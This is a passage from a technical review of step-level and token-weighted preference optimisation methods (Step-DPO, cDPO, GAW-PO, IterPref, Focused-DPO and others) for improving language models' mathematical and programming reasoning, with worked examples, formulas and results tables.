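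The lower-scoring step in a tree may still be correct, because two correct steps can have different scores if one leads to an easier calculation or if the search sampled too few continuations. *CPL* (2024) therefore includes the estimated difference in advantage in the loss, so that training can distinguish clear preferences from marginal ones. *TPO* (2024) ranks several branches at once and adjusts each step's reward according to how similar the paired steps are.

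### Wrong solutions and eightfold data efficiency

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why wrong solutions can help or harm training. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on increasing amounts of this data, then compared several ways of using further solutions written by the fine-tuned models.

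They measure credit as a change in value, as in the pens example, but for whole steps instead of tokens. With $Q_i$ as the value after step $i$, the advantage of that step is

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

They estimate $Q_i$ by sampling five continuations and counting the step as successful if any of them is right. If a single continuation succeeds with probability $q$, this "best of five" succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^5$. A step that lowers $q$ from 0.6 to 0.4 barely changes the value, from 0.99 to 0.92, while a step that lowers $q$ to 0.02 reduces it to 0.10. The estimate therefore drops sharply only for mistakes from which the model rarely recovers.

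The method, which Setlur and colleagues call per-step DPO, samples eight wrong solutions for each problem. It finds the first step with the lowest value in each solution and discards everything after that step. DPO then compares the shortened wrong solution with a correct one.

They also prove an equivalence. If both steps in a pair follow the same opening, and the sampling of chosen steps depends on advantage in a particular way, DPO has the same optimum as maximising

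$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\; e^{A_i/\beta}\right]$$

This amounts to imitating the model's own steps, with more weight on those that raise the chance of success. At a beta of 0.3, the setting for GSM8K, a step with an advantage of +0.5 gets 5.3 times the weight of one with zero advantage, and a step with an advantage of −0.5 gets about a fifth. *GPO* (2025) proves a similar result for pairs determined by advantage alone.

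However, the main algorithm as written does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the correct solution does not have to begin the same way as the wrong one. The loss can therefore still penalise correct steps before the mistake. If the experiments followed this description, they mainly tested the effect of dropping the text after the error.

Ordinary DPO on random pairs of right and wrong solutions did not improve on SFT, and it did worse as the number of problems grew. Tuning beta did not fully prevent this. Setlur and colleagues blame poor credit assignment, which also makes irrelevant steps in correct solutions more likely. Later studies found clear gains from DPO on whole mathematics solutions, so this failure is not inevitable.

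The eightfold figure means that SFT alone would need eight times as many synthetic problems to reach about the same accuracy as per-step DPO. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions already gave a factor of two, so the incorrect solutions contributed a further factor of roughly four.

Accuracy improves slowly with data, so using eight times as much produces a fairly small gain. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate under SFT falls as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Multiplying $D$ by eight therefore cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, so a model that gets 60% of MATH problems wrong would get about 54% wrong. The eightfold figure also leaves out the computation needed to estimate the values.

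In a small experiment, GPT-2 had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, where the only hard choice is the first node after the centre. Here the pairs did share an opening, as the theorem requires. Per-step DPO sharply reduced test errors when it started from a checkpoint that had not yet memorised the training graphs, but from an over-trained checkpoint it was no better than more SFT. Once the model has memorised the answers, every step seems likely to succeed, so the estimates no longer identify the hard choice.

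### The cost and error of finding the first wrong step

Step-DPO relies on people or GPT-4 to find the first mistake, which is expensive, and the paper's main text gives no error rate for these labels. Sampling needs no labeller but takes many continuations. Eight continuations per step for 32 six-step solutions come to 1,536 per problem.

Xu and colleagues avoid this computation by labelling every step with the label of its solution's final answer, then training a process reward model on those labels. Every correct step in a wrong solution is mislabelled, but similar steps also occur in right solutions, so the model can learn an average. Preparing the data took 8.5 hours of A100 GPU time. When the reward model picked the best of 15 answers, using additional continuations to make the labels more accurate changed accuracy by only about a point.

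Sampled labels are least reliable on hard problems. Suppose the model succeeds from a correct partial solution 20% of the time. All five samples then fail with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$, which gives a correct step an estimated value of zero. If four such steps precede the real mistake, the chance that at least one of them gets a value of zero is about 80%. The method takes the earliest step with the lowest value, so it would usually cut the solution too early and label a correct step as the mistake. With a success rate of 60%, the same risk is 4%.

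Setlur and colleagues warn of a related feedback loop. If the model often writes a useless step and still reaches the right answer, sampling can give that step a high estimated value. Training then makes the step more common, and later estimates of its value are even higher.

More recent work still relies on such estimates. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels the steps for its Step-DPO baseline with a process reward model that uses eight sampled completions per step. For multi-step agents, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), CausalFlow instead changes a suspect step and checks whether the outcome improves. This gives a validated pair of a wrong step and its correction, but requires rerunning the task.

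### Solutions that recover from a mistake

A solution can fail because of an error that comes after the first wrong step. For example, a model may make a mistake in step 2, correct it in step 3 and fail because of a different error in step 7. Step-DPO would train on step 2 and discard everything after it, including the correction and the error that caused the failure. The value estimates of Setlur and colleagues would more likely identify step 7, because the chance of success stays high after a mistake that the model usually corrects.

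Solutions that reach the right answer can also contain mistakes. In one example, Betty has half the money for a 100-dollar wallet. The model wrongly states that she needs 200 dollars, but doesn't use that figure and reaches the right answer. When Setlur and colleagues deliberately added mistaken steps like this to correct solutions, fine-tuning on those solutions made the model worse than the SFT checkpoint, and it often repeated the same kinds of mistakes. Per-step DPO then raised accuracy by more than six points. Adding pairs that reject low-value steps from correct solutions also reduced errors on MATH at every dataset size.

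Lu and colleagues removed such cases by discarding correct solutions that contained words such as "error" or "apologies". They then checked 87 of the remaining solutions and found mistakes in only 2 of 369 steps. This filtering makes the chosen responses cleaner but removes the examples from which a model could learn to correct itself.

Step-DPO has the same gap. Its prefix is always correct, so the chosen step never follows a mistake, and training teaches the model to avoid errors but not to detect them. Learning to recover would require pairs that begin after an error, with a correction as the chosen step and a continuation that builds on the error as the rejected one. This matters more for current reasoning models, which often backtrack when an approach fails. In their long solutions, an early wrong step may be a normal part of reaching the right answer.

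## Token weights in preference losses

Step-DPO penalises every token of the first wrong step, including any sound plan in it. Token-weighted losses compare two whole responses, as DPO does, but give each token its own weight in the reward or penalty. They don't require the responses to be split into steps or to share an opening, so they work on ordinary preference pairs. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the weights.

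### The weighted loss

Write $\ell_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of token $t$ between the trained model and the reference model. With a weight $a_t$ on each chosen token and $b_t$ on each rejected token, the margin becomes

$$m = \beta\sum_t a_t\,\ell_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_t b_t\,\ell_t(y_l)$$

and the loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$. Setting every weight to 1 gives back DPO. Most methods treat the weights as constants during an update, so a rejected token simply has the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,b_t$ where DPO has $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, point out a theoretical cost. A weighted sum of token log-ratios is no longer the log-ratio of two probability distributions over responses, so the algebra that links DPO to the KL-penalised objective no longer applies exactly.

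This example reuses the eggs problem, with the chosen solution "3×4=12. 12−5=7" and the rejected solution "4+4+4=12. 12−5=8". The table shows the direct change in the logits of three rejected tokens on the first update, with a beta of 0.1. The weights are set by hand to single out the error.

| Rejected token | Probability | Weight | Change under DPO | Change with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first "4" | 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
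| "12" after "4+4+4=" | 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.0005 | −0.00005 |
| "8" after "12−5=" | 0.30 | 1 | −0.035 | −0.035 |

With these weights, the wrong subtraction loses more probability than the sound choice of repeated addition, which is the reverse of what happens under DPO. Training still pushes the probability of the opening "4" down somewhat, because it raises the probability of "3", the chosen solution's token at the same position, and this takes probability from every alternative.

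Weighting only the rejected side also stops the terms for shared openings from cancelling. If the chosen tokens keep a weight of 1, the combined coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)(1-b_t)$. This is positive when $b_t < 1$, so the shared opening gains probability whether or not it is correct.

### Contrasting a right and a wrong model

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, began with 100 wrong GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B. They sampled 64 continuations after each token in a solution. The critical token was the first one after which all 64 failed. In one solution it was "owed", where "paid" would usually have led to the right answer. When they made the model use a different token in place of the critical one, 31% of single attempts succeeded, and 90% of the solutions had at least one success in 64 attempts. The 90% partly follows from the definition, since at least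 one continuation from just before the critical token had already succeeded.

Sampling this much for every token of a training set would cost too much, so their method, cDPO, estimates the critical tokens with two extra models:

1. The starting model writes 64 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, and a checker compares the final answers with the known ones.
2. One copy of the model trains on a random correct solution per problem. Another trains on half of the wrong solutions. Call their token probabilities $p$ and $q$.
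3. A random correct solution becomes the chosen response, and the most frequent wrong one becomes the rejected response.
4. Each rejected token gets a score between 0 and 1, where the sum runs over the vocabulary:

$$s_t = \frac{p(y_t)^2/q(y_t)}{\sum_v p(v)^2/q(v)}$$

5. The weighted loss trains the starting model with $a_t = 1$ and $b_t = 1 - s_t$.

Suppose only "7" and "8" can follow "12−5=". If $p$ gives "8" a probability of 0.2 and $q$ gives it 0.6, then "8" has a score of 0.04 and a weight of 0.96, so the error gets almost the full penalty, as intended.

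However, the formula gives a correct but uncommon token a high weight even when the two models agree completely, because $s_t$ then equals $p(y_t)$ and the weight is $1 - p(y_t)$. If both models give the opening "4" a probability of 0.4, its weight is 0.6, and its logit falls by 0.038 on the first update, slightly more than the logit of the wrong "8". Near-certain tokens such as "12" get weights close to zero, but DPO hardly changes those anyway.

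The table shows the results on these 2024 models in per cent. The likelihood term is the one that Pang and colleagues used.

| Training | GSM8K: Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | DeepSeekMath-7B | MATH-500: Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.4 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 42.2 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 61.2 | 82.1 | 67.1 | 17.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 59.7 | 87.8 | 66.5 | 17.0 | 41.2 | 33.4 |
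| SFT, then TDPO | 62.3 | 83.3 | 69.6 | 17.8 | 42.2 | 32.4 |
| DPO | 59.6 | 88.9 | 63.1 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 33.0 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 67.5 | 89.7 | 68.9 | 18.4 | 43.8 | 34.8 |
| cDPO | 67.9 | 90.8 | 72.9 | 19.6 | 45.6 | 35.0 |

DPO from the base model lowered three of the six scores by 1.0 to 2.4 points. cDPO and the likelihood term, which uses no information about tokens, both raised those three scores above the base model's. cDPO scored higher than the likelihood term on all six, but usually by less than two points, and by only one problem on MATH-500 with DeepSeekMath.

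Part of that lead may come from the learning rate. Lin and colleagues doubled it for cDPO to make up for the weights below 1 on rejected tokens. Chosen tokens still had a weight of 1, so doubling the rate also doubled the push towards correct solutions. Chosen solutions became much more likely under cDPO, while plain DPO made them less likely. The comparison did not include a run with the same learning rate and one uniform weight on all rejected tokens, which would have separated the effect of the learning rate from that of the token weights.

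Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, also contrast two models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, but weight both responses:

$$w_t = k\exp\!\Big(\mu\,\mathrm{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t)}{\pi^-(y_t)},\,L,\,U\Big)\Big)$$

The clamp keeps the log-ratio between $L$ and $U$. The constant $\mu$ is positive for chosen responses and negative for rejected ones, so a rejected token gets more weight when $\pi^-$ assigns it the higher probability. If the two models assign a token the same probability, its weight is $k$, which avoids cDPO's bias against uncommon tokens. Liu and colleagues tried three ways to build the models: opposite prompts, separate SFT on the chosen and the rejected responses, and, most successfully, DPO run once normally and once with the labels swapped.

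The theory behind TIS-DPO starts from an ideal dataset in which all tokens in chosen responses have the same expected reward, as do all tokens in rejected responses. The weights correct real data towards that ideal. Liu and colleagues tested the method on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, so its mathematics and programming scores come from later comparisons by others.

### Weights from the model's own signals

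*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that takes its token weights from an earlier DPO run. A token with implicit reward $\hat r_t$ under the earlier model gets a weight of $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in a chosen response and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in a rejected one. A rejected token that DPO has already made less likely therefore gets a larger penalty. The weights tend to stay close to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a rejected token whose probability fell tenfold has a reward of −0.23 and a weight of only 1.12.

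The derivation drops a normalising term because it does not depend on the trained model. This leaves the best model for a single pair unchanged, but with many pairs the term differs from pair to pair, so dropping it changes how much weight each pair gets.

The main experiments used only chat tests. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 30.6% to 41.7% with DPO and 43.9% with TGDPO. Training DPO until its loss stopped falling cut the win rate back to 30.7%, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%. TGDPO did almost as well, at 42.8%, with token rewards from a much weaker DPO model. Zhu and colleagues call this robustness, but it could also mean that the exact placement of the weights matters little.

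*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) recomputes token weights at every step, after a short warm-up with ordinary DPO, instead of keeping them fixed, because the tokens with the largest rewards change during training. In one DPO run, the fifth of tokens with the largest rewards early on overlapped only 56% with the top fifth at the end. A small network computes each weight from the size of the token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model, which measures how uncertain that model is about the next token. The weights average 1 within each response.

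These inputs were chosen because, if a token's true reward is $r_t$ and its estimate has variance $\sigma_t^2$, the weights that give the least noisy margin are proportional to $|r_t|/\sigma_t^2$. Entropy is used as a proxy for the variance, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86. The result is about the margin's precision and does not imply that heavily weighted tokens are errors. Because the weights depend on how much DPO has already changed each token's probability, they may also reinforce penalties that DPO misplaced early in training.

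Se-DPO's main tests were chat tests too. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ArmoRM labels, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 40.8% for DPO, 41.2% for weights frozen after the warm-up, and 50.6% for Se-DPO. The frozen weights came from a point where token rewards were still mostly noise, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of updating the weights. Full Se-DPO training also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, another chat test, from 7.9 to 6.9, while DPO raised it to 8.2.

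*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference model as a judge. The model is given both responses, without their preference labels, and outputs a single token indicating which is better. The attention from that token to each response token, averaged over both orders of presentation, becomes the response token's weight. Huang and colleagues scale the weights to sum to the response's length, as in DPO, and report gains on three chat tests.

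The tokens with the highest average weights were mostly words such as "True", "No", "Neutral" and "Yes". Attention within a response sums to one before scaling, so words common in very short answers get high averages for that reason alone, although a judge's attention may well favour them too. In mathematics, a judge whose attention is concentrated on the answer could put most of the penalty on the final number instead of on the step that made it wrong.

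### Agreement with the chosen response's gradient

GAW-PO does not try to measure how important a token is. It estimates whether penalising the token would undo what the chosen response teaches. Deng and colleagues apply a related idea to wrong solutions in GRPO. The procedure works as follows:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters to the SFT checkpoint. They are never trained and serve only to make gradients cheap to compute, with about 160 million values instead of 7 billion.
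2. For each chosen response, add up the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this division, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum. Call the result $g_{\text{pair}}$, and its average over the dataset $g_{\text{all}}$.
3. For each rejected token with gradient $g_t$, compute

$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, g_{\text{all}}\rangle\big)$$

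4. Set the token's weight to $b_t = \sigma(-s_t/M)$, where $M$ is the largest absolute score in the same response.
5. Train the whole model with the weighted loss, keeping the weights fixed and leaving chosen tokens at 1.

A rejected token with a high score gets a small weight, because raising its probability would also raise the probability of the chosen response. Forward-mode differentiation computes the inner products for all tokens of a response in one pass, without storing each token's gradient. Computing the weights for about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run.

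The weights vary less than the description suggests. Since $s_t/M$ is between −1 and 1, every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73, and the worst token gets at most 2.7 times the penalty of the best one. The average weight is 0.489, so the method also roughly halves the total penalty on rejected responses.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7B OLMo 3 Instruct SFT checkpoint on the OLMo developers' preference data. With a beta of 0.1, GAW-PO scored higher than DPO on MATH (70.4 against 68.7), HumanEval+ (73.5 against 71.6) and LiveCodeBench (24.8 against 21.4). DPO also improved on the SFT checkpoint on all three benchmarks, so it had not caused a loss of ability there. GAW-PO used five times DPO's learning rate in this comparison. When both methods used the higher rate, they behaved similarly at this beta, so the learning rate probably explains much of the difference.

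The methods' scores diverged when beta became small. DPO's average over 11 tests peaked at a beta of about 0.02, fell sharply at smaller values, and was almost zero at 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average at 0.002, scoring 47.8 compared with 39.9 for the SFT checkpoint.

### A different preference model

TDPO, a 2024 method, gives every token the same weight and changes the divergence penalty. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, restate its objective, which at every position favours tokens with a high advantage and penalises divergence from the reference model. Let $K(y)$ be the sum, over all positions in a response, of the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token probabilities to the trained model's. If $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin, TDPO's margin is

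$$m_{\mathrm{TDPO}} = m + \beta\big(K(y_w) - K(y_l)\big)$$

Moving away from the reference model along the rejected response now reduces the margin. The loss therefore limits the changes that a penalty causes there, regardless of which tokens are wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues change the preference model itself. Instead of one preference between whole responses, their method, TBPO, assumes one at every position $t$, between the next token of the chosen response and the next token of the rejected one. In its logistic form, the loss for a pair is

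$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_t(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_t(y_l)+c_t\big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. The correction $c_t$ allows for the two tokens following different text. If the chosen response is already in a better position, $c_t$ is positive and the update is weaker. One version of the method learns this correction and another estimates it from KL divergences. Each position has its own sigmoid, so a pair of tokens that the model already separates widely stops contributing while the others continue.

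Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way reaches the best token-level policy, provided the token-level preference model is true. Wrong solutions with correct steps violate that condition, because the loss treats every rejected token as the worse one. Matching tokens by position can also leave a mistake out of the loss. In the eggs example, the chosen solution has 11 tokens and the rejected one has 13, so the sum stops before the rejected solution's final "=" and "8", which contain its only mistake.

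The method nevertheless had the best GSM8K scores in its own comparison, after training on chat preferences:

| Model | SFT | DPO | TDPO | TIS-DPO | TBPO, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.5 | 34.9 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.7 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 79.2 |

DPO raised both scores, and TBPO raised them 4 to 5 points more than DPO did. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.4 points.

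### Where a weighted loss reversed a decline

Many papers on token weighting cite damage to correct tokens as their motivation, but few measure a decline in mathematical or programming ability that their method could reverse.

| Method | Tests of mathematics or code | DPO below its starting point? | Did the method reverse the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | GSM8K, MATH-500 | in 3 of 6 cases | in all 3, as did the likelihood term |
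| TDPO | GSM8K, MATH-500 | in 4 of 6 cases, by up to 1.8 points | in 3 of the 4 |
| TIS-DPO | GSM8K, MATH, AIME and code, all by later authors | no | no loss to reverse |
| TGDPO | none in the main experiments | not measured | not measured |
| Se-DPO | none in the main experiments | not measured | not measured |
| Attention weights | none among the reported gains | not measured | not measured |
| GAW-PO | MATH, AIME, Omega 500 and three code tests | only at a very small beta | yes |
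| TBPO | GSM8K | no | no loss to reverse |

The cDPO row compares training from the base model, while the TDPO row compares training from the SFT checkpoint.

GAW-PO's comparison also covered two older token-weighting methods. TI-DPO weights a token by how strongly the output depends on it, and AAO reduces the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response. Both averaged slightly below plain DPO over the 11 tests, while TIS-DPO averaged 0.3 points above it.

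### Uniform and random weights

Dutulescu and colleagues used two controls at a beta of 0.002 to separate the effect of where the penalty falls from the effect of its size. The first gave every rejected token the average weight, 0.489, and the second gave each one a random weight between 0 and 1. The table shows means over three runs, in per cent.

| Test | Before | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
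|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| MATH | 67.7 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 68.8 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| MBPP+ | 56.4 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.3 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 26.2 |

In mathematics, the location of the penalty made no measurable difference. All three sets of weights raised MATH scores by nine points, at a setting where plain DPO collapsed.

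A uniform weight is enough to prevent collapse, probably because it penalises a joint fall in the log-probabilities of both responses, much as an anchoring term does. If both fall by 10, DPO's margin does not change, but with a weight of 0.489 on the rejected side, the margin shrinks by $0.511 \times 10\,\beta$ and the loss rises. cDPO's weights also penalise a joint fall, but weights that average 1 within each response, like those of Se-DPO, do not.

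In programming, there is good evidence that the placement of token weights can prevent a loss of performance. Compared with the starting checkpoint, uniform weights lowered the HumanEval+ score by six points and random weights lowered it by 15, while GAW-PO raised it by more than six. The 13-point gap between GAW-PO and uniform weights is about 21 of 164 problems, far more than the variation between runs.

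It is less clear whether the weights protected programming skill or an output habit, such as how the model marks off its code. In a variant of GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the dataset average $g_{\text{all}}$ with the averages of several clusters of chosen responses. The HumanEval+ score was 63.0 with two clusters but 75.6 with four or eight. Such a large difference after a small design change could come from an output habit as easily as from programming skill. The LiveCodeBench score changed by only two points. The paper doesn't report how many answers the scorer could not read.

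The random control is also harsher than necessary, because its random weights, which lie between 0 and 1, vary more than GAW-PO's. Shuffling the learned weights within each response would have kept their spread and changed only which tokens received them.

Wang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2025 about the weight DPO already gives each pair, the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. In their Pythia-2.8B run, they sorted the pairs into three groups by this coefficient and compared how far each group moved the model towards its final answers. Pairs with larger coefficients did not consistently move it further. They conclude that the coefficient works more as a regulariser than as a reward signal, limiting overfitting by reducing the effect of pairs the model has already learned.

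They found this for whole pairs and did not test token weights. GAW-PO's results fit the same pattern in mathematics, where a weaker penalty accounted for the whole benefit, but not in programming.

### Testing whether the weights find errors

To check the token weights in cDPO, Lin and colleagues took 100 wrong GSM8K solutions per model, found the lowest-scoring token in each, and sampled 64 continuations with that token kept and 64 with it replaced.

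| Model | Token kept | Token replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 27.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 20.0 | 35.1 |

Replacing the token clearly helped, so the scores do identify places where a solution can still be corrected. But between 16% and 27% of attempts succeeded with the token still in place, so the scores often miss the critical token as originally defined, which is one after which all 64 continuations fail. The test also lacks a comparison with other tokens. cDPO's score is low for any unlikely token, and steering a model away from an unlikely choice might improve its accuracy even if that choice was not the error. Replacing the least probable token in each solution would have been a suitable control.

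The evidence for GAW-PO's weights is three annotated examples. In one, the prompt asks for a list and forbids any other text, but the rejected response opens with a code-block marker. That marker gets a large weight, while the same marker gets a small one in another example where nothing forbids it. In a chemistry answer, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. The weights also tend to peak where an error begins and drop on the tokens that complete it, which makes sense because the rest of a wrong word follows almost automatically from its start.

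These examples show that the weights depend on context, but agreement with the chosen response is not the same as correctness. In the eggs problem, the chosen solution begins with "3" and the rejected one with "4". Raising the probability of one token lowers that of the other at that position, so GAW-PO would probably treat the sound choice of repeated addition as a conflict and penalise it more than the correct steps that follow. None of the three examples is a mathematical derivation or a program, where a failed test could have confirmed where the error was. Dutulescu and colleagues also did not replace the heavily weighted tokens to see whether the answers improved.

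## Locating the faulty part of a program

The token weights used in mathematics are based on indirect evidence, such as the difference between two models' probabilities. Programs offer better evidence because running them produces error messages, variable values and a record of which lines executed. A researcher can also replace a suspect line and repeat the tests. The credit problem is more severe in programming, since one wrong character can make a program fail every test even when the rest of the code is correct.

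### An off-by-one error

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and produces this:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so `sum_to(4)` returns 6 instead of 10, and the function fails every test in which n is at least 1. The third line should be `for i in range(1, n + 1):`.

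If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, the program has 24 tokens. The only wrong one is the bracket after `n`, where there should be a plus sign. The table shows how many tokens each signal directly makes less likely.

| Signal | Tokens pushed down | Sound tokens among them |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, for a failing program | 24 | 23 |
| DPO against the repaired program | 7 | 6 |
| DPO that penalises only the changed line | 2 | 1 |
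| Penalty on the wrong token alone | 1 | 0 |

Under DPO, the 17 tokens before the bracket cancel, but the loop body and the return statement are still penalised because they come after a mistake. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) identify this penalty as DPO's main weakness in programming in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*. The same tokens in the repaired program offset much of the penalty. However, passing and failing programs sampled from one model are often nearly identical, so a lot of correct code follows the fault.

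### Comparing a failing program with its repair

The third row of the table corresponds to a method that Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref*, built around debugging. Later work calls it Target-DPO. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes a programming task, a solution and a test file.
2. If the solution fails, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again, for up to five rounds. The share of passing programs rises from 36.7% to about 67.5%.
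3. The final passing version becomes the chosen response, and a random earlier version becomes the rejected one.
4. A program compares the two versions line by line and marks the lines of the rejected version that the repair changed.
5. Training applies the DPO loss, but counts only the marked lines of the rejected version. The chosen version counts in full.

Filters remove cosmetic changes and pairs with more than 20 marked lines, which leaves about 59,000 pairs.

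The table compares IterPref with plain DPO on the same pairs. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the original HumanEval and MBPP problems. BigCodeBench contains tasks that require calling functions from many software libraries, and its Hard subset has 148 problems.

| Model | Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | none | 71.3 | 62.3 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
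| | DPO | 65.2 | 67.2 | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| | IterPref | 72.0 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 21.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | none | 78.7 | 69.0 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| | DPO | 73.8 | 69.0 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| | IterPref | 85.4 | 69.8 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

DPO lowered HumanEval+ scores by five to six points on both models, and IterPref prevented both losses. The credit assignment argument predicts this kind of result, but besides moving the penalty, the mask also works as an anchoring term, like the reduced weights in GAW-PO. It gives the unchanged code in the rejected version a token weight of 0, so in the off-by-one example it raises the probability of the first two lines, whereas DPO does not change it.

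Further runs on CodeQwen help to separate these effects. The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| none | 77.7 |
| DPO | 75.5 |
| IterPref, also penalising one or two lines on each side of the change | 76.4 |
| SFT on the repaired programs | 80.8 |
| IterPref | 82.2 |

Training the model to imitate the repaired programs, without any rejected responses, gave about two thirds of IterPref's gain. But widening the penalty by a line or two lowered the score by almost six points, so the penalty's location seems to matter. DPO with an ordinary likelihood term scored slightly lower on average than plain DPO, so the term did not protect these models. When Wu and colleagues also restricted the chosen response to its changed lines, the model lost its basic ability to write programs, so precise location is evidently not enough without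 support for complete, correct code.

The training setup may also have contributed to the losses under DPO. IterPref used a learning rate of 0.00001 for 7B models, ten times the rate at which SimPO damaged Llama-3's arithmetic. If the DPO runs used the same rate, a lower rate might have reduced the losses. The starting model matters too. Sivapiran and Uddin found that relative changes in functional scores after preference tuning ranged from +42% for one model to −40% for another.

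### Points where continuations diverge

*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) locates faults without a debugger. The model being trained writes ten programs and tests for each problem. A ranking method similar to PageRank scores programs higher for passing high-scoring tests, and scores tests higher when high-scoring programs pass them. Focused-DPO then uses the tests that the top program passes to judge which programs are correct. It splits each pair of a correct and an incorrect program into a shared opening, a differing middle and a shared ending, and takes the middle as the error-prone point. It favours pairs with short middles.

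To check that these points matter, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct continue from each version of the middle. From the correct middle, 90.0% of attempts passed, compared with 3.2% from the incorrect one. Part of this gap arises because the method puts every difference between a passing and a failing program in the middle, so a model that simply writes the shared ending will pass from the correct middle and fail from the incorrect one. Still, the result shows that the model rarely repairs the fault afterwards.

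The loss doubles the weight of the middle and ignores the ending of the rejected program:

$$m = 2\beta\log\rho(\text{middle}_w) - 2\beta\log\rho(\text{middle}_l) + \beta\log\rho(\text{ending}_w)$$

On the same Qwen model, DPO raised HumanEval+ from 84.1 to 85.4, and Focused-DPO raised it to 87.8. On MBPP+, DPO raised the score from 71.4 to 74.3, and Focused-DPO raised it to 76.2. DPO left the LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged, moving it from 31.2 to 31.0, while Focused-DPO raised it to 33.9. The paper's headline gain of 42.86% on hard LiveCodeBench problems is a relative increase from 3.4% to 4.8%, or about four more problems solved out of 270.

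Dropping the rejected ending without doubling any weight gave 87.2 on HumanEval+, so this change alone accounts for most of the advantage over DPO on that benchmark. A weight of 5 on the middle cut the score to 76.8, well below the starting model, so a penalty that is too large can do harm even in the right place.

Ren and colleagues tested Focused-DPO independently, alongside their own method, StructureCoder. StructureCoder removes one block, such as a loop or an if statement, from a correct program and has the model fill the gap given the surrounding code. Tests show which versions of the block pass and which fail, and the loss is computed only on the block.

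| Model | Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none | 80.5 | 62.4 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| | DPO | 80.5 | 64.0 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| | Focused-DPO | 81.1 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 10.8 |
| | StructureCoder | 82.3 | 64.6 | 16.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none | 84.1 | 71.7 | 18.2 | 16.8 |
| | DPO | 84.1 | 71.4 | 19.1 | 17.5 |
| | Focused-DPO | 84.8 | 72.5 | 18.2 | 17.9 |
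| | StructureCoder | 87.2 | 74.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 |

In most cases, Focused-DPO's lead over DPO shrank to a point or less. On a 1.5B model, Focused-DPO scored below DPO on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+. StructureCoder did better, but its lead does not come only from locating the faulty code, because it also extracts many more training pairs from the same 5,000 problems.

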